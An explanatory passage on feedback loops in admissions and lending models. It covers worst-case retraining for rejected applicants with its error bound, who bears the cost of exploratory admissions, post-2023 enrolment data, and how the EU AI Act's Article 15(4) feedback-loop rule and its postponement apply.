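*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* offers a method for colleges and lenders that keep a strict cutoff. Valdrighi and colleagues use the known outcomes of accepted applicants. For each rejected applicant, they set a lower and an upper limit on the chance of success, and they train the model to keep the average loss small even if the true chance is at the less favourable limit.

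Assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying a loan limits what a rejected applicant's chance could be. If the chance can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of credit score, and accepted applicants at the cutoff repay 50% of the time, then an applicant one unit below the cutoff must have a chance between 35% and 65%. Two units below, the range is 20% to 80%. Data from other accepted applicants may narrow these ranges.

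"Worst case" here refers to the model's loss, so the method doesn't assume that rejected applicants would fail. If the range includes 50%, predicting 50% gives the smallest worst-case loss.

In the earlier counterexample, every applicant would succeed but the model accepts only 10%. Ordinary retraining on accepted applicants lowers the predicted chance of success for the other 90% to 0.7%. With no information about these applicants, the worst-case method gives 47% instead, close to the 50% that the model would predict if it had everyone's outcomes. But 47% is still below the cutoff, so the college still doesn't admit the applicants whose outcomes would correct the remaining error.

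Valdrighi and colleagues also prove a limit on the long-run error. Let η be the factor by which ordinary retraining with everyone's outcomes shrinks the distance from the stable model in each round. Let κ be the most that one worst-case refit can differ from a refit with everyone's outcomes. If η is below 1, the distance from the stable model is eventually at most about

κ/(1 − η).

For a logistic regression, κ is at most proportional to the average width of the ranges, where accepted applicants count as having zero width. If the lender rejects half of all applicants and knows nothing about them, this average is 0.5. If the lender can narrow each rejected applicant's range to 10 percentage points, the average is 0.05 and the limit on the error is a tenth as large. The limit increases with the strength of the feedback from the model to the population, from 2κ when η is 0.5 to 10κ when η is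 0.9. The theorem proves that the model stays within this distance, but not that it settles.

In a simulated lending market, the average range for rejected applicants narrowed to 8 percentage points (about 16% to 24%). Among the methods without access to everyone's outcomes, worst-case retraining came closest to the stable model. A method that combined predictions with inverse-probability weights diverged, probably because a strict cutoff gives many applicants no chance of acceptance.

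The main weakness is the assumed limit on how quickly chances change between similar applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues gave the method the correct limit in their main test. Setting it 50% too high moved the model about a third further from the stable solution, though its average loss didn't change noticeably. Setting it too low brought the model closer in this test, but the guarantee may no longer hold.

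A lender with a strict cutoff can't learn the correct value from accepted borrowers alone, because their repayments don't show how quickly repayment changes below the cutoff. In a further test, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated the value from a small number of randomly accepted applicants, so even this method works best with some random admissions.

### Who bears the cost

Exploration means admitting some people who will fail. A student may leave with debt and no degree, and a borrower who defaults may find it harder to get another loan. In the lending simulation, approving people who were more likely to default than repay lowered their credit scores. The institution can limit this harm by exploring mainly near the cutoff, where the expected loss is small, and by stopping when the data are good enough. But it often knows least about applicants far below the cutoff.

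The existing rule also harms applicants by rejecting some who would have graduated. That is a reason to compare exploration with the existing rule rather than with one that makes no mistakes.

When the number of places is fixed, exploration also takes places from other applicants. If the college has underestimated a group, some of the people admitted through exploration will be better than those they replace, so exploration can eventually improve the whole intake. This doesn't compensate the applicants who lose their places. The argument also weakens once the college has learned what it needed to know, so a temporary programme is easier to defend than a permanent one.

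The law may bar a college or employer from directly equalizing admission or hiring rates across groups. Baek and Makhdoumi note that quotas for demographic groups are illegal in the United States, where the Supreme Court ended affirmative action in college admissions in 2023. They treat equal rates as a benchmark that a firm can approach by recruiting more widely, for example from new institutions, or by assessing applicants more carefully. A random draw from everyone below the cutoff doesn't use group membership, but it may bring in few members of a small group.

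Early data showed that Black enrolment fell at three-quarters of colleges after the 2023 ruling. Baek and Makhdoumi suggest this could mean that decades of affirmative action had not led to a self-sustaining state. The decline would fit a programme that was too mild to have a lasting effect in their model, but it would also fit causes that no admissions model controls, such as unequal schools. They acknowledge that they are simplifying a complex issue. The decline is evidence against the idea that affirmative action had already ended a trap, but it doesn't identify the mechanism.

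### The feedback-loop rule in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require providers of some screening models to address feedback loops. Article 15(4), as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they enter use. Providers must design these systems to minimise the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any feedback loops that do occur. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that high-risk systems include those that decide university admissions or assess people's creditworthiness.

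The rule was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for these uses. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

Systems already in use before the new date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private college could therefore use an older model for years without complying, unless routine retraining counts as a significant design change.

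It is also unclear whether the rule covers a model that a college refits once a year. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15(4) as covering models that update continuously, not those trained once on a fixed dataset, and an annual refit falls between the two. They add that feedback can also reduce the accuracy of a fixed model, so its provider may still have to address the loop under the general accuracy requirement in Article 15(1).

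Article 15(4) doesn't prescribe a remedy, so a provider could choose random admissions, weighting or another method. To check whether the remedy works, the provider needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus extends that permission to organisations that use these systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that this use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary, that organisations must first consider less sensitive or synthetic data, and that the amendment doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.
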